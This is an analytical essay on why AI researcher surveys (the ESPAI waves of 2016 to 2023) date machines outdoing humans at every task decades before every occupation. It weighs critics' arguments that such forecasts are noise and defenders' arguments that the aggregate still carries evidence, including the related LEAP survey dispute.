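# What contradictory milestone dates imply about the value of AI timeline surveys

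## The two survey questions and their reversed dates

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. To collect such forecasts, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran a large survey of AI researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey has one question about when machines will outdo people at every task and another about when they will do so in every occupation. Taken together, the 2023 respondents gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. But an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should already be able to do every occupation, and the second date should not be 69 years after the first.

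Papers on AI risk and on economics cite these dates, so it matters how the contradiction arose. Researchers' answers may contain little information about the future, or only rough information. Or the two groups of respondents may have had different events in mind. Which explanation is right depends largely on details of the survey that short summaries leave out.

### Who answered

The respondents had recently published at leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first wave, for which the team contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and received 352 responses. In 2022 the team surveyed a random half of the authors at the same two conferences and received 738 responses. In 2023 it added four venues, paid participants 50 dollars each, and received 2,778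 responses from about 18,500 working email addresses, a rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports both later waves and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, two years after the 2023 survey.

Those totals overstate how many people answered each question. To keep the survey to about 15 minutes, the software randomly chose which questions each person saw, and most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. For human-level machines, some participants got the question about tasks and others the question about occupations, according to AI Impacts' page on the 2023 wave. That left 1,714 usable answers on tasks and 774 on occupations. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should hold the same opinions, apart from sampling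 noise.

### What the questions asked

The first milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The second, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable." An occupation counts as fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, so both milestones use the same standard of performance. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the milestones don't depend on whether employers would actually replace anyone.

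The survey's wording rules out economic deployment as a requirement for FAOL, but readers can easily miss this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

The wording of the definitions gives good reason to think that HLMI implies FAOL. The FAOL definition refers to machines that could "carry out the task" for any occupation, which treats an occupation as a kind of task. If an occupation is a task, then "every task" in the HLMI definition covers it. If it is instead a collection of tasks, "every task" covers each of them and also the work of coordinating them, such as deciding what to do next, noticing that something has gone wrong, and dealing with a customer's unusual request. The survey's designers seem to have seen it this way from the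 start. Their 2016 materials list the occupation question as one of three ways of asking about HLMI and call the two questions "logically similar."

By 2025 Grace and colleagues were a little more careful, writing that achieving HLMI "seems to either imply having already achieved FAOL, or suggest being close." "Being close" allows for a short delay, but hardly one of seven decades.

If the implication holds, it puts a constraint on anyone's probabilities. Every future in which HLMI has arrived by some year t is also a future in which FAOL has arrived by t. There may be additional futures in which machines can do all the jobs while some task that nobody does for a living still defeats them. Those can only add to the FAOL side. So for every year t,

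P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

The year in which FAOL reaches a 50% probability therefore can't be later than the year for HLMI. If one milestone implies another, a forecast that dates the implied milestone later contains an ordering violation. Probabilities that follow such rules are coherent, but coherence is a much weaker property than accuracy, since someone who gives both milestones a 99% chance of arriving within a week is also coherent.

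The two questions differed in their wording and in what preceded them. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that nothing would seriously set back scientific work. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents assigned to it estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated and named one more that they expected to be among the last. Grace and colleagues do not claim to know what accounts for the gap, and whether these differences could explain it is a large, separate question.

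### How three answers become one year

Each respondent was again randomly assigned one of two formats for the timing forecasts and kept it throughout. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave the probability that the milestone would be feasible within each of three horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last horizon was 40 years, an error from an earlier wave that the team kept so that the waves would stay comparable. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents gave the number of years until the probability that the milestone would be feasible reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed-years format produces later dates, and nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave the two equal weight in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the later journal paper.

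Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve that relates years to probability. The team first discards incoherent answers. In 2023 it dropped answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell as the horizon got longer, since anything that has happened within 10 years has also happened within 20. It kept answers of "never" and recorded them as 100 million years.

Next comes the curve. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points by making the squared misses in probability as small as possible. With two parameters and three points, the curve usually cannot pass through all of them. Then they average the heights of all the individual curves year by year:

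F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. People call it the median forecast, but it is the median of the averaged curve and may not match the middle respondent's answer, or anyone's. Suppose half the sample were sure of HLMI by 2050 and the other half were sure it would not come this century. The averaged curve would stay at 50% from 2050 to 2100, even though no respondent would give a probability of 50% for any of those years.

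In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the 2023 data and looked at the individual FAOL curves for 2080 and 2100. The probabilities form two large clusters, one near zero and the other near one. The 2116 date is roughly where the two groups balance.

### The dates

In every wave with published dates, the occupation milestone comes out later than the task milestone.

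| Wave | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 date for FAOL is 2136 in the main text of the journal paper, but 2138 in its appendix and in some other accounts. Rounding probably explains the difference, since the original 2016 results put the milestone 122 years away in the body of the paper and 120 in the abstract. The 2022 date for HLMI also appears as 2059 in places, because the team later made small changes to its code and data cleaning. These discrepancies are all much smaller than the gap.

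The reversal also holds at the 10% level, where the curves depend less on what people think about the far future. The gap there is 10 to 21 years. In 2023, respondents collectively gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and the same chance that machines would do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply by 2037.

The results of the 2024 wave took a long time to appear. Grace described them as "coming soon" in the FAQ posted on the AI Impacts blog on October 31, 2025, and the *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* review of April 2026 still treats the 2023 wave as the most recent large survey. AI Impacts has now published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The title continues "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought," which suggests that the expected dates have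 moved closer again. But AI Impacts' announcement gives no year for HLMI or FAOL, so it does not show whether the reversal has shrunk. Adamczewski's reanalysis allows a much closer look, but it uses the 2023 data.

### The same reversal without any curves

The reversed dates might be an artifact of the curve fitting. The year 2116 is 93 years after the 2023 survey, but respondents in the fixed-years format considered nothing beyond 50 years, so the shape of the gamma distribution determines their forecasts after that point. Fitting could in principle also reverse two forecasts that were originally in order.

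Adamczewski gives the answers as people typed them, which removes the suspicion. These are the 2023 responses in the fixed-years format:

| Horizon | HLMI, median | FAOL, median | HLMI, mean | FAOL, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 0% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| 20 years | 30% | 2% | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% | 54.6% | 24.7% |

The last row is the most telling because FAOL had ten more years in which to happen, which should have raised its probability. The median respondent still gave it 10%, compared with 50% for HLMI.

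In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for an even chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. For a 10% chance, the medians were 5 and 40 years, and for a 90% chance, 50 and 100 years. Mean years are not useful here because a handful of people who wrote "never" push the average for FAOL into the hundreds of thousands. The reversal therefore appears in both formats, at every horizon and every probability the survey used.

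### What a comparison of two random groups proves

No respondent gave a date for both milestones, so no one was on record as contradicting themselves. The reversal is still evidence about individuals, because respondents were split between the two questions at random. It therefore can't be explained by assuming that the two groups simply held different views.

Each person who answered the 2023 survey in the fixed-years format was assigned either the HLMI or the FAOL question, so we see only one of the two answers. Let h be the probability a person would state for HLMI within 40 years if assigned that question, and let f be the probability they would state for FAOL within 50 years if assigned that one instead. If HLMI implies FAOL and the person's answers would be coherent, f must be at least as large as h.

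If f is at least h for every respondent, then the mean of f is at least the mean of h. The same holds for the medians, because anyone whose f is at or below some figure also has an h at or below it. Averaging coherent answers therefore cannot produce an incoherent group result here. But the random groups give estimated means of 24.7% for f and 54.6% for h. The mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, even when no respondent gave both numbers, so h exceeds f by about 30 percentage points on average.

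Sampling error is unlikely to explain this difference. The HLMI figure rests on 837 people in this format, and the FAOL figure on roughly half of 774. Even if answers were as spread out as possible, with everyone at either 0 or 100 percent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, and the observed difference is ten times that.

The low response rate, 15% of the invited researchers, doesn't explain the difference between the two dates either. A skewed sample could make both dates too early or both too late, but it cannot create a difference between two random portions of the same sample. People skipping the question they were assigned could in theory create one, but more than 90% of those who saw any given question answered it.

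The share of respondents who are incoherent is less certain. Someone who respects the ordering contributes zero or less to the average of h minus f, and no one can contribute more than 100 points, so an average of 30 requires at least 30% of respondents to violate the ordering. The share would be that low only if all of those respondents were certain of HLMI and gave FAOL no chance, so the true share is presumably a good deal higher and could be nearly everyone.

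This result has two limits. It concerns how people would answer if assigned one question or the other, and a researcher who saw both definitions side by side might well notice the problem and fix it. The more serious limit is that the answers are incoherent only if HLMI implies FAOL. Someone who read "task" as a short, well-specified piece of work could put FAOL decades after HLMI without contradicting anything they believe.

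### Smaller reversals

The surveys contain other dates that look out of order. They are less dramatic, and not equally good as evidence.

In 2023, according to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, respondents put HLMI 24 years away and the solution of a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. The two dates can be consistent even though HLMI means that machines can do every task better than human workers, because a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still fail at a problem that has defeated all of them. The difference is also just three years, and only about 250 people answered each of the questions on specific tasks, so little can be concluded from this reversal.

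The occupation of AI researcher is a stronger case because people already do the work. In 2016 the aggregate date for HLMI was 45 years away. Grace and colleagues report the 2016 results by region of undergraduate study, with the automation of AI researchers expected in 80 years by respondents from Europe, 109 by those from Asia and 124 by those from North America. The reversal also appears within the Asian and North American groups, which expected HLMI in 30 and 74 years respectively. By 2023 the predicted dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers both fell after HLMI, whereas in 2016 the date for surgeons had come before it.

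These occupation dates come from the people who went on to answer the FAOL question. Their 2023 forecasts put all four occupations before the automation of all occupations, as consistency requires. The 2016 regional figures contain one reversal, where the Asian group dated the automation of AI researchers five years after full automation. That group can have had at most a few dozen members, and curve fitting or a few skipped questions could explain the reversal. The large reversals appear between respondents who had been thinking about occupations and those who had been thinking about tasks.

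## The case that the contradiction leaves the surveys with little value

Several readers of the 2016 results concluded that AI researchers had no settled opinion about when machines would outdo people, and gave dates only because a survey asked for them. On this view the reversal is mainly a symptom, and neither date tells us much. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A forecast is evidence about the future only so far as it tracks a belief that the forecaster formed from knowledge of the subject.
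2. When the survey team asked about "all occupations" instead of "every task," the date moved by some 70 years, and in the wrong direction.
3. Answers that move this much when the wording changes mostly track the wording.
4. So the dates are weak evidence about when either milestone will arrive.

Premise 2 nearly restates the data, provided the two questions describe the same event or nearly so. The raw answers seem to conflict even more than the fitted dates. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 0.01% chance, a thousandfold difference. That ratio is a little misleading, since 0.01% probably just means "no." In the fixed-probabilities format, the median time to a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for FAOL.

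The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which goes from "the wording affects the answers" to "not much else does." The first claim doesn't establish the second. You can still use a bathroom scale that reads five kilograms heavy on carpet to tell a child from an adult. To support premise 3, critics need a reason to think respondents had no informed belief for the wording to distort, and they have offered several.

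### Forecasts without a model

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), he argues that most talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI) being near or far away doesn't come from any model of future progress in machine learning. He considers having no model worse than having a wrong one.

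Yudkowsky's main example is a conference panel on which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them offered answers, one a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them and the other a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. A few months later, a result on Winograd schemas reached about 70%, up from the 50s or 60s. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who knows what ten years of research cannot achieve should be able to make some easy two-year predictions.

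He then turns to the survey's two dates, which he gives as 44 and 121 years. He attributes the gap to people having to estimate something they couldn't estimate, and to their social sense of "what the desirable verbal behavior is supposed to be."

The panel story supports a weaker conclusion than he draws from it. The panelists had spoken confidently, so it was fair to ask what their confidence rested on. Most survey respondents could answer without being confident. Someone who gives HLMI an even chance by 2060 and declines to call anything impossible within two years can be expressing the same uncertainty in both answers. His criticism best fits the respondents who gave probabilities near zero or one, as many did on the occupation question.

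Yudkowsky makes another argument, which would hold even if the two dates had agreed. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a fission chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. On this account, people say "fifty years" when a problem feels hard with today's tools, and it can feel equally hard two years and fifty years before the solution. If so, researchers' beliefs about HLMI could be sincere and consistent yet carry no information about when it will arrive. Yudkowsky picked cases in which the technology arrived early. He grants that people also said "decades" when it really was decades, and his point is that they said the same thing in both cases.

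One commenter under the essay objected that the two groups' questions differed in more than wording. The occupation group had just dated a series of jobs, each harder to automate than the last, and a wish to be consistent would push each answer later than the one before. The commenter still thought the gap was strong evidence that respondents hadn't thought for five minutes before taking the survey, though less extreme than Yudkowsky made it sound. That seems about right, since respondents can't have held their answers very firmly if five earlier questions could move them by decades.

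### Answers that suit an audience

The phrase "desirable verbal behavior" doesn't specify who desires the behavior. A blogger who signs as Peter offers a specific guess in *Do AI Experts Exist?* (Peter, 2017), after rejecting kinder explanations. Some jobs consist mostly of status, like being queen of England, and the law protects others, like pumping gas in New Jersey, but he doubts that machine-learning researchers had these in mind. He also considered reading the occupation question as being about actually replacing people, but decided that was wishful thinking. If anything, the word "unaided" in the HLMI definition should have made that milestone look further off.

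Perhaps researchers say what people want to hear. Funders want to hear that AI will solve problems within a researcher's career, which favors an early HLMI date, while voters want to hear that it won't cause mass unemployment until today's workers have retired, which favors a late FAOL date. Peter concludes that either most machine-learning researchers are liars, or they understand the timing of HLMI so poorly that they don't notice when their estimates shift by half.

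The theory fits the direction of the gap but has trouble explaining the other answers. Respondents who wanted to calm voters about jobs would surely have given late dates for truck driving and retail work. Yet Grace and colleagues found in 2016 that respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027 and work in retail by 2031. The survey was also confidential, so respondents had no audience to please, although they could have answered out of habit as they would in public. Peter had doubts too. He thought the size of the effect was strange, and he noted that senior researchers, who have the least career left, seemed to give later dates for human-level AI. The 2017 paper found no reliable relation between seniority and HLMI dates, which doesn't support the theory much either.

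Peter responded to the result by widening his own 90% interval for human-level AI from 10–300 years to roughly 8–400 (counting the years as very fast emulated minds would experience them). If the survey answers are noise, they are a reason to be less sure about when AI will arrive, but not to expect it earlier or later.

### Opinions made up on the spot

Premise 3 can hold even if every respondent is honest. The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander observes in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) that most people don't have worked-out answers to most questions. In a 2010 poll, more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than supported letting "homosexuals" serve. Respondents knew that the words meant the same thing. Alexander argues that many of them formed an opinion while answering, and a friendlier or colder word swayed it. People with strong views on either side would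 have given the same answer to both wordings.

Answers about AI timelines should be even more sensitive to wording than answers about gay rights. Most people have at least met the principles involved in a question about gay rights, whereas many of the surveyed researchers had built a vision program or helped a robot arm assemble cars, and might never have considered human-level AI in these terms. Alexander thinks small changes in wording can have large effects when a question is this unfamiliar.

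He also suggests that forecasters may choose numbers for how they sound. "Platt's law," after Charles Platt, is the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. Thirty years is far enough off that nobody will ask which current research leads there, and near enough that the forecaster doesn't sound like a pessimist. The forecaster's career will also probably be over by then. Someone who chooses a number this way will give the same number of years whenever you ask, so the predicted date should get one year later every year.

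Alexander checked this against the survey's narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. A group with fixed dates in mind would not have changed its predicted dates between 2016 and 2022, while a group following Platt's law would have moved them by six years. The median milestone's predicted date moved by three years.

But the two headline dates don't follow the law. The HLMI date went from 2061 to 2060 over those six years, so it got closer about as fast as time passed. The FAOL date moved 28 years later, far more than the law predicts. The law also can't explain the reversal, since a habit of saying "about thirty years" would put both milestones at the same distance. Alexander's broader idea, that people give a number that sounds reasonable, could still be right if different numbers sound reasonable for "every task" and "all occupations". But then it is too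 flexible to test with these data. Alexander also does not conclude that the forecasts are worthless.

### How much thought the respondents gave it

Even Katja Grace, who led the surveys, put little weight on researchers' direct timeline estimates when she discussed the 2016 results on a podcast in August 2018, published as *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). She said that directly asking researchers when high-level AI will appear is "probably pretty uninformative," and that nobody should take their answer as a main guess, though she counted it as a small amount of evidence. When Robert Wiblin asked whether respondents might have barely thought about the question, she said this seemed likely. The team had aimed for about 12 minutes for the whole survey, which included many other questions, some with a dozen parts.

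She also described how the team tested the questions. They watched individual researchers answer and asked after each question what the researcher thought it meant. Some had completely misunderstood, for instance because they hadn't noticed that a question had moved from human-level AI to superintelligence. The team rewrote the questions over several rounds, so the final versions were better than most, but Grace still said that people don't read questions very carefully.

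Twelve minutes limits only how long people thought during the survey, and they might have thought about the question before. When Grace and colleagues asked, 39% of respondents said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI or something like it would arrive, while 33% said "a little" or "very little." These answers suggest that many researchers were not considering the question for the first time, though people may overstate how much they have thought about a subject. An obvious test is whether the gap between tasks and occupations is smaller among those who had thought about the question most, but in 2018 Grace said the team had not yet done anything with these answers.

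Another result supports the critics. Individual forecasts for HLMI in 2016 ranged from near certainty within 15 years to almost no chance within a century, yet more than half of those asked told AI Impacts that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when it would exist. In 2023, 44% still said so, according to Grace and colleagues. People who had discussed the subject seriously with colleagues would presumably have noticed how much their forecasts differed.

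### How the 2017 paper presented the dates

Grace's doubts in 2018 made the original paper look worse to some critics. The abstract of the 2017 paper gives 45 years for all tasks and 120 years for all jobs in a single sentence, without noting that the two conflict, and ends by saying that the results will inform researchers and policymakers. A quick reader would assume the two dates were consistent. In the discussion section, Grace and colleagues ask why anyone should think AI experts can foresee progress. They concede that political experts have done worse than crude extrapolation, then give reasons for optimism, such as the regularity of long-run technological trends and the benefits of averaging many predictions, but they don't mention the conflict there. Peter even suspected them of playing it down, because the abstract gives the rounder figure of 120 years for all jobs.

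The team was much more open about the conflict elsewhere. On its web page about the survey, AI Impacts lists it among the interesting things to note. In the abstract of the 2025 journal paper, Grace and colleagues put a "however" between the dates, and in the text they call the gap surprising.

A survey can be informative even if it is badly summarized, so none of this affects the argument's premises. But a bad summary makes the contradiction more harmful, because someone who reads only the 2017 abstract can quote whichever date suits them and never learn that the same survey produced another one.

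### The gap between Asia and North America

Critics can also point to a disagreement between regions in the 2016 data. Respondents who had been undergraduates in North America predicted HLMI 44 years later than those who had been undergraduates in Asia. The gap between the United States and China was similar, at 76 years versus 28. A regression by Grace and colleagues implies that respondents educated in North America expected HLMI to take about 2.9 times as many years as those educated in Asia, after adjusting for gender, citations, seniority and answer format.

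The date depends on whom you ask as well as how you ask. The regional gap bears on premise 3 in an unexpected way, and isn't simply another reason to call the date worthless. This is easiest to see with both differences side by side.

| Years until a 50% chance (2016) | Educated in Asia | Educated in North America | Difference by region |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | 74 | 44 |
| FAOL | 104.2 | 168.6 | 64.4 |
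| Difference by question | about 74 | about 95 | |

The Asian group gave earlier dates than the North American group on both questions and on all four specific occupations, although both groups read the same wording. Grace and colleagues found that Asian-educated respondents expected HLMI significantly sooner than North American ones in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Besides the wording, something respondents brought to the survey evidently shaped their answers in a consistent direction.

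It is unclear whether the respondents brought knowledge to their answers. The two groups publish at the same conferences and presumably know much the same facts about machine learning, and many of the Asian-educated researchers now work outside Asia. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021), Grace was tempted by a cultural explanation for the gap, in which culture has more influence on people's estimates when they have less contact with the thing they are estimating. The truck-driver dates fit this explanation, since the regions differed by less than half a year on a technology that was already on the road. The retail dates, 10 years for Asia and 20 for North America, don't fit so well.

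So the regional gap is evidence against the claim that respondents had no opinions, but it supports the weaker claim that their opinions came largely from something other than evidence about AI. The weaker claim would be enough for the critics' conclusion, because premise 1 requires a belief formed from knowledge. The gap may also have narrowed. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the Asian-educated group's forecast for HLMI was only 11 years earlier than everyone else's, although "everyone else" is a broader comparison group than North America. The difference between the two questions was still about 70 years.

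### The 2025 dispute over the LEAP survey

The same worry came up in November 2025 over a different survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One LEAP question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario had AI doing about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs and household robots loading dishwashers. Respondents had no option for less progress, which Bouchard argued could anchor their answers. Bouchard thought the slow scenario was close to AGI, while Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, thought most of it was close to what AI could already do.

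Bouchard's other objection was easier to settle. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match. The pseudonymous writer titotal explained the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (titotal, 2025). To adapt one of titotal's examples, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The share of the panel the expert should predict is

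0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%,

which is well above the probability the expert actually holds. Nobody knows how many respondents worked this out and how many simply wrote down their probability. David Mathers, a forecaster on the panel with a strong record, admitted that he had misread the question.

The institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that forecasters can be scored in 2030 on how a panel votes, but not on a private judgment about whether progress was "rapid." Ezra Karger of the institute said the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that one faulty question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest.

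Tereick answered the anchoring objection by arguing that respondents would have heavily favored the slow scenario if it had struck them as a wildly high floor, but they gave it only 28%. Bouchard replied that nobody can detect a wording effect from one version of a question. If AI Impacts had asked only about HLMI, the 2047 date would have looked sound. This is the dispute's most useful addition to the critics' case. The AI Impacts surveys look unusually unreliable partly because their designers checked for wording effects, and a survey that asks its main question only one way may have the same problem undetected. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, accepted that framing always has an effect, but thought people could reasonably dispute whether automating all tasks and automating all occupations are the same thing. He also warned against concluding that there is no signal because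 there is noise.

Mathers largely withdrew his advice that Bouchard move her own forecast toward the panel's. But he would not accept that surveys have "zero value" for finding out what experts think, and he suggested testing more versions of each question. Bouchard had not quite claimed that they have zero value, but she now doubted whether she should keep citing the AI Impacts survey at all. She said she would prefer long, open-ended interviews that bring out people's reasons.

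Mathers also pointed out that discarding the surveys would undermine Bouchard's frequent argument that people in the effective altruism movement were out of step with expert opinion on AGI. If no survey can establish what experts think, she couldn't know whether the movement disagreed with them. Bouchard replied that she had relied mainly on another poll, in which 76% of respondents thought current approaches were unlikely to scale to AGI, but that she was no longer sure how far to trust it.

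## The case that the median is still useful evidence

The people who run the survey don't claim the 2047 date is accurate. In the 2025 journal paper, Grace and colleagues write that researchers' predictions shouldn't be seen as "a reliable guide to objective truth" but can be "one important piece of the puzzle." The same passage appeared earlier in the preprint, and Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* quotes it from there. The other evidence they list includes extrapolated trends, economic models and the judgments of professional forecasters.

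So the defenders only need to show that the median should move a sensible reader's beliefs a little. They have four independent arguments for this.

### Noisy answers can average out

In 2021 Filan asked Grace whether anyone should pay attention to results that varied so much with the wording and with the continent where respondents had studied. She said the differences should lower our confidence "quite a lot," but that very noisy answers can still be good evidence once you average them. In her October 2025 FAQ for AI Impacts, she similarly wrote that respondents disagree so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate, but that this leaves open whether their combined judgment is any good. Before the survey, AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) had also concluded that individual predictions are often off by decades but that the aggregate "may still be quite informative."

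If one researcher says 2035 and another says 2095, at least one of them is wrong by 30 years or more. Their average, 2065, could still be right. With more than a thousand people answering, the errors specific to each person should mostly cancel out.

Errors that respondents share on a question don't cancel, however many people you ask. A larger sample only tells you more precisely what the average researcher would answer. Grace and colleagues warn that the 2023 forecast has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one because the sample was larger, not because respondents had come to agree. They also count wording effects as evidence against the aggregate answers as well as the individual ones. To cancel those errors, you would have to average over wordings too, and Grace's defense in 2021 depended on asking in enough different ways and on the answers varying around some sensible middle.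 Nobody knows whether the truth lies between the HLMI and FAOL dates, which is a separate question from whether their errors cancel.

The survey includes a third kind of timeline question, which Grace took from Robin Hanson. Respondents estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their own subfield has covered since they joined it, and the team extrapolates at the same pace. A subfield that covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Grace told Filan that she generally feels better about asking people about things they are experts in and working out the rest from their answers.

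This seems to support the earlier date, but fairly weakly. HLMI requires even the slowest subfield to reach human level, which can happen long after a typical one does. The projection also assumes steady progress, whereas 60% of the 2023 respondents said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time there and only 17% said the first half. Allowing for acceleration would make the projected date earlier. But Grace recalled that excluding newcomers to a field from the 2016 data pushed the projection out to hundreds of years.

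### What researchers would have noticed

In the same interview, Grace also argued that if human-level AI is far away, researchers probably have little idea how many decades it will take. But if it were only five years away, it would be surprising for almost all of them to think it was much further off. Researchers who can't choose between 2047 and 2116 might still notice if human-level AI were about to arrive.

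A likelihood ratio makes this more exact. It compares how probable a piece of evidence is under two hypotheses. Suppose you start with a 20% chance that HLMI will arrive within five years, and then a survey finds that hardly any researchers expect it so soon. You think there is a 90% chance of that result if HLMI is further off. If it really is within five years, you think there is only a 30% chance that so many researchers would miss it. The numbers are invented, but the calculation is general:

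likelihood ratio = 0.30 / 0.90 = 1/3

new odds = (0.20 / 0.80) × 1/3 = 1/12

Odds of 1 to 12 are a probability of about 8%, so the survey has more than halved your estimate without anyone giving a correct date. The same result doesn't help you choose between 2047 and 2116, because hardly any researchers would expect HLMI within five years in either case, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

The contradiction barely weakens this argument. In 2023 the two groups disagreed about almost all later dates, but neither gave its milestone more than about a 10% chance of being reached within four years.

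The median is weaker evidence because researchers have missed milestones that were about to be reached. Alexander looked at five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the 2022 survey closed. Respondents had put them five, four, five, ten and nine years away, about as far off as other hard problems. They also put winning at poker in 2027, although judges counted that milestone as achieved in 2019. If researchers are this likely to miss something so close, the 30% in the example is too low. Raising it to 80% makes the likelihood ratio 8/9, which lowers the 20% prior only to 18%.

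A defender of the median can reply that HLMI should come with much more warning, because it requires every task, while one product release can bring several narrow abilities at once. That seems right, but the warning only helps if respondents notice it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. So researchers seem to notice more than most people, but not soon enough.

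A harder test may come in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive that year if nobody deliberately slows progress. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The 2023 survey put the automation of AI researchers after 2047. If Lifland and colleagues are right, most respondents were decades off about something four years away, which is close to the case that Grace thought would be surprising. Even if they are wrong, researchers' failure to notice something in 2023 is poor evidence about whether it is close at the end of 2026.

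### Looking at changes instead of dates

A survey with a wording problem could still measure changes in expectations, as long as the wording stays the same. AI Impacts has kept almost all of its questions identical for this reason.

Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues tested both changes among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format and found that neither was likely to be due to chance (p = .0001 for HLMI and .0052 for FAOL). The dates for all four occupations also moved earlier, as did those for 21 of the 32 narrower tasks, though the task dates moved by only one year on average. The wider choice of venues in 2023 doesn't explain the shift, since respondents who had published at the original two venues gave answers similar to those of the full sample.

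*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly describes the precise dates as highly sensitive to definitions and methods, but calls the movement toward earlier dates robust.

The argument makes a prediction that we can check. If each wording adds a fixed error, both dates should move by the same number of years, and 13 is not 48. Perhaps the wording stretches the distance instead of adding to it. Counting from the year of each survey:

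| Wave | Years to a 50% chance of HLMI | Years to a 50% chance of FAOL | FAOL divided by HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 120 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 38 | 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 24 | 93 | 3.9 |

From 2022 to 2023, the median time remaining until HLMI fell by 37% and the median time until FAOL fell by 35%. We would expect such similar declines if both groups had revised the same belief and the occupation wording multiplied the time by nearly four.

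The assumption of a constant error fails between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast time until HLMI fell by 16% while the forecast time until FAOL rose by 18%. An error that always adds the same number of years, or always multiplies the forecast by the same factor, can't make one change of belief move the two forecasts in opposite directions.

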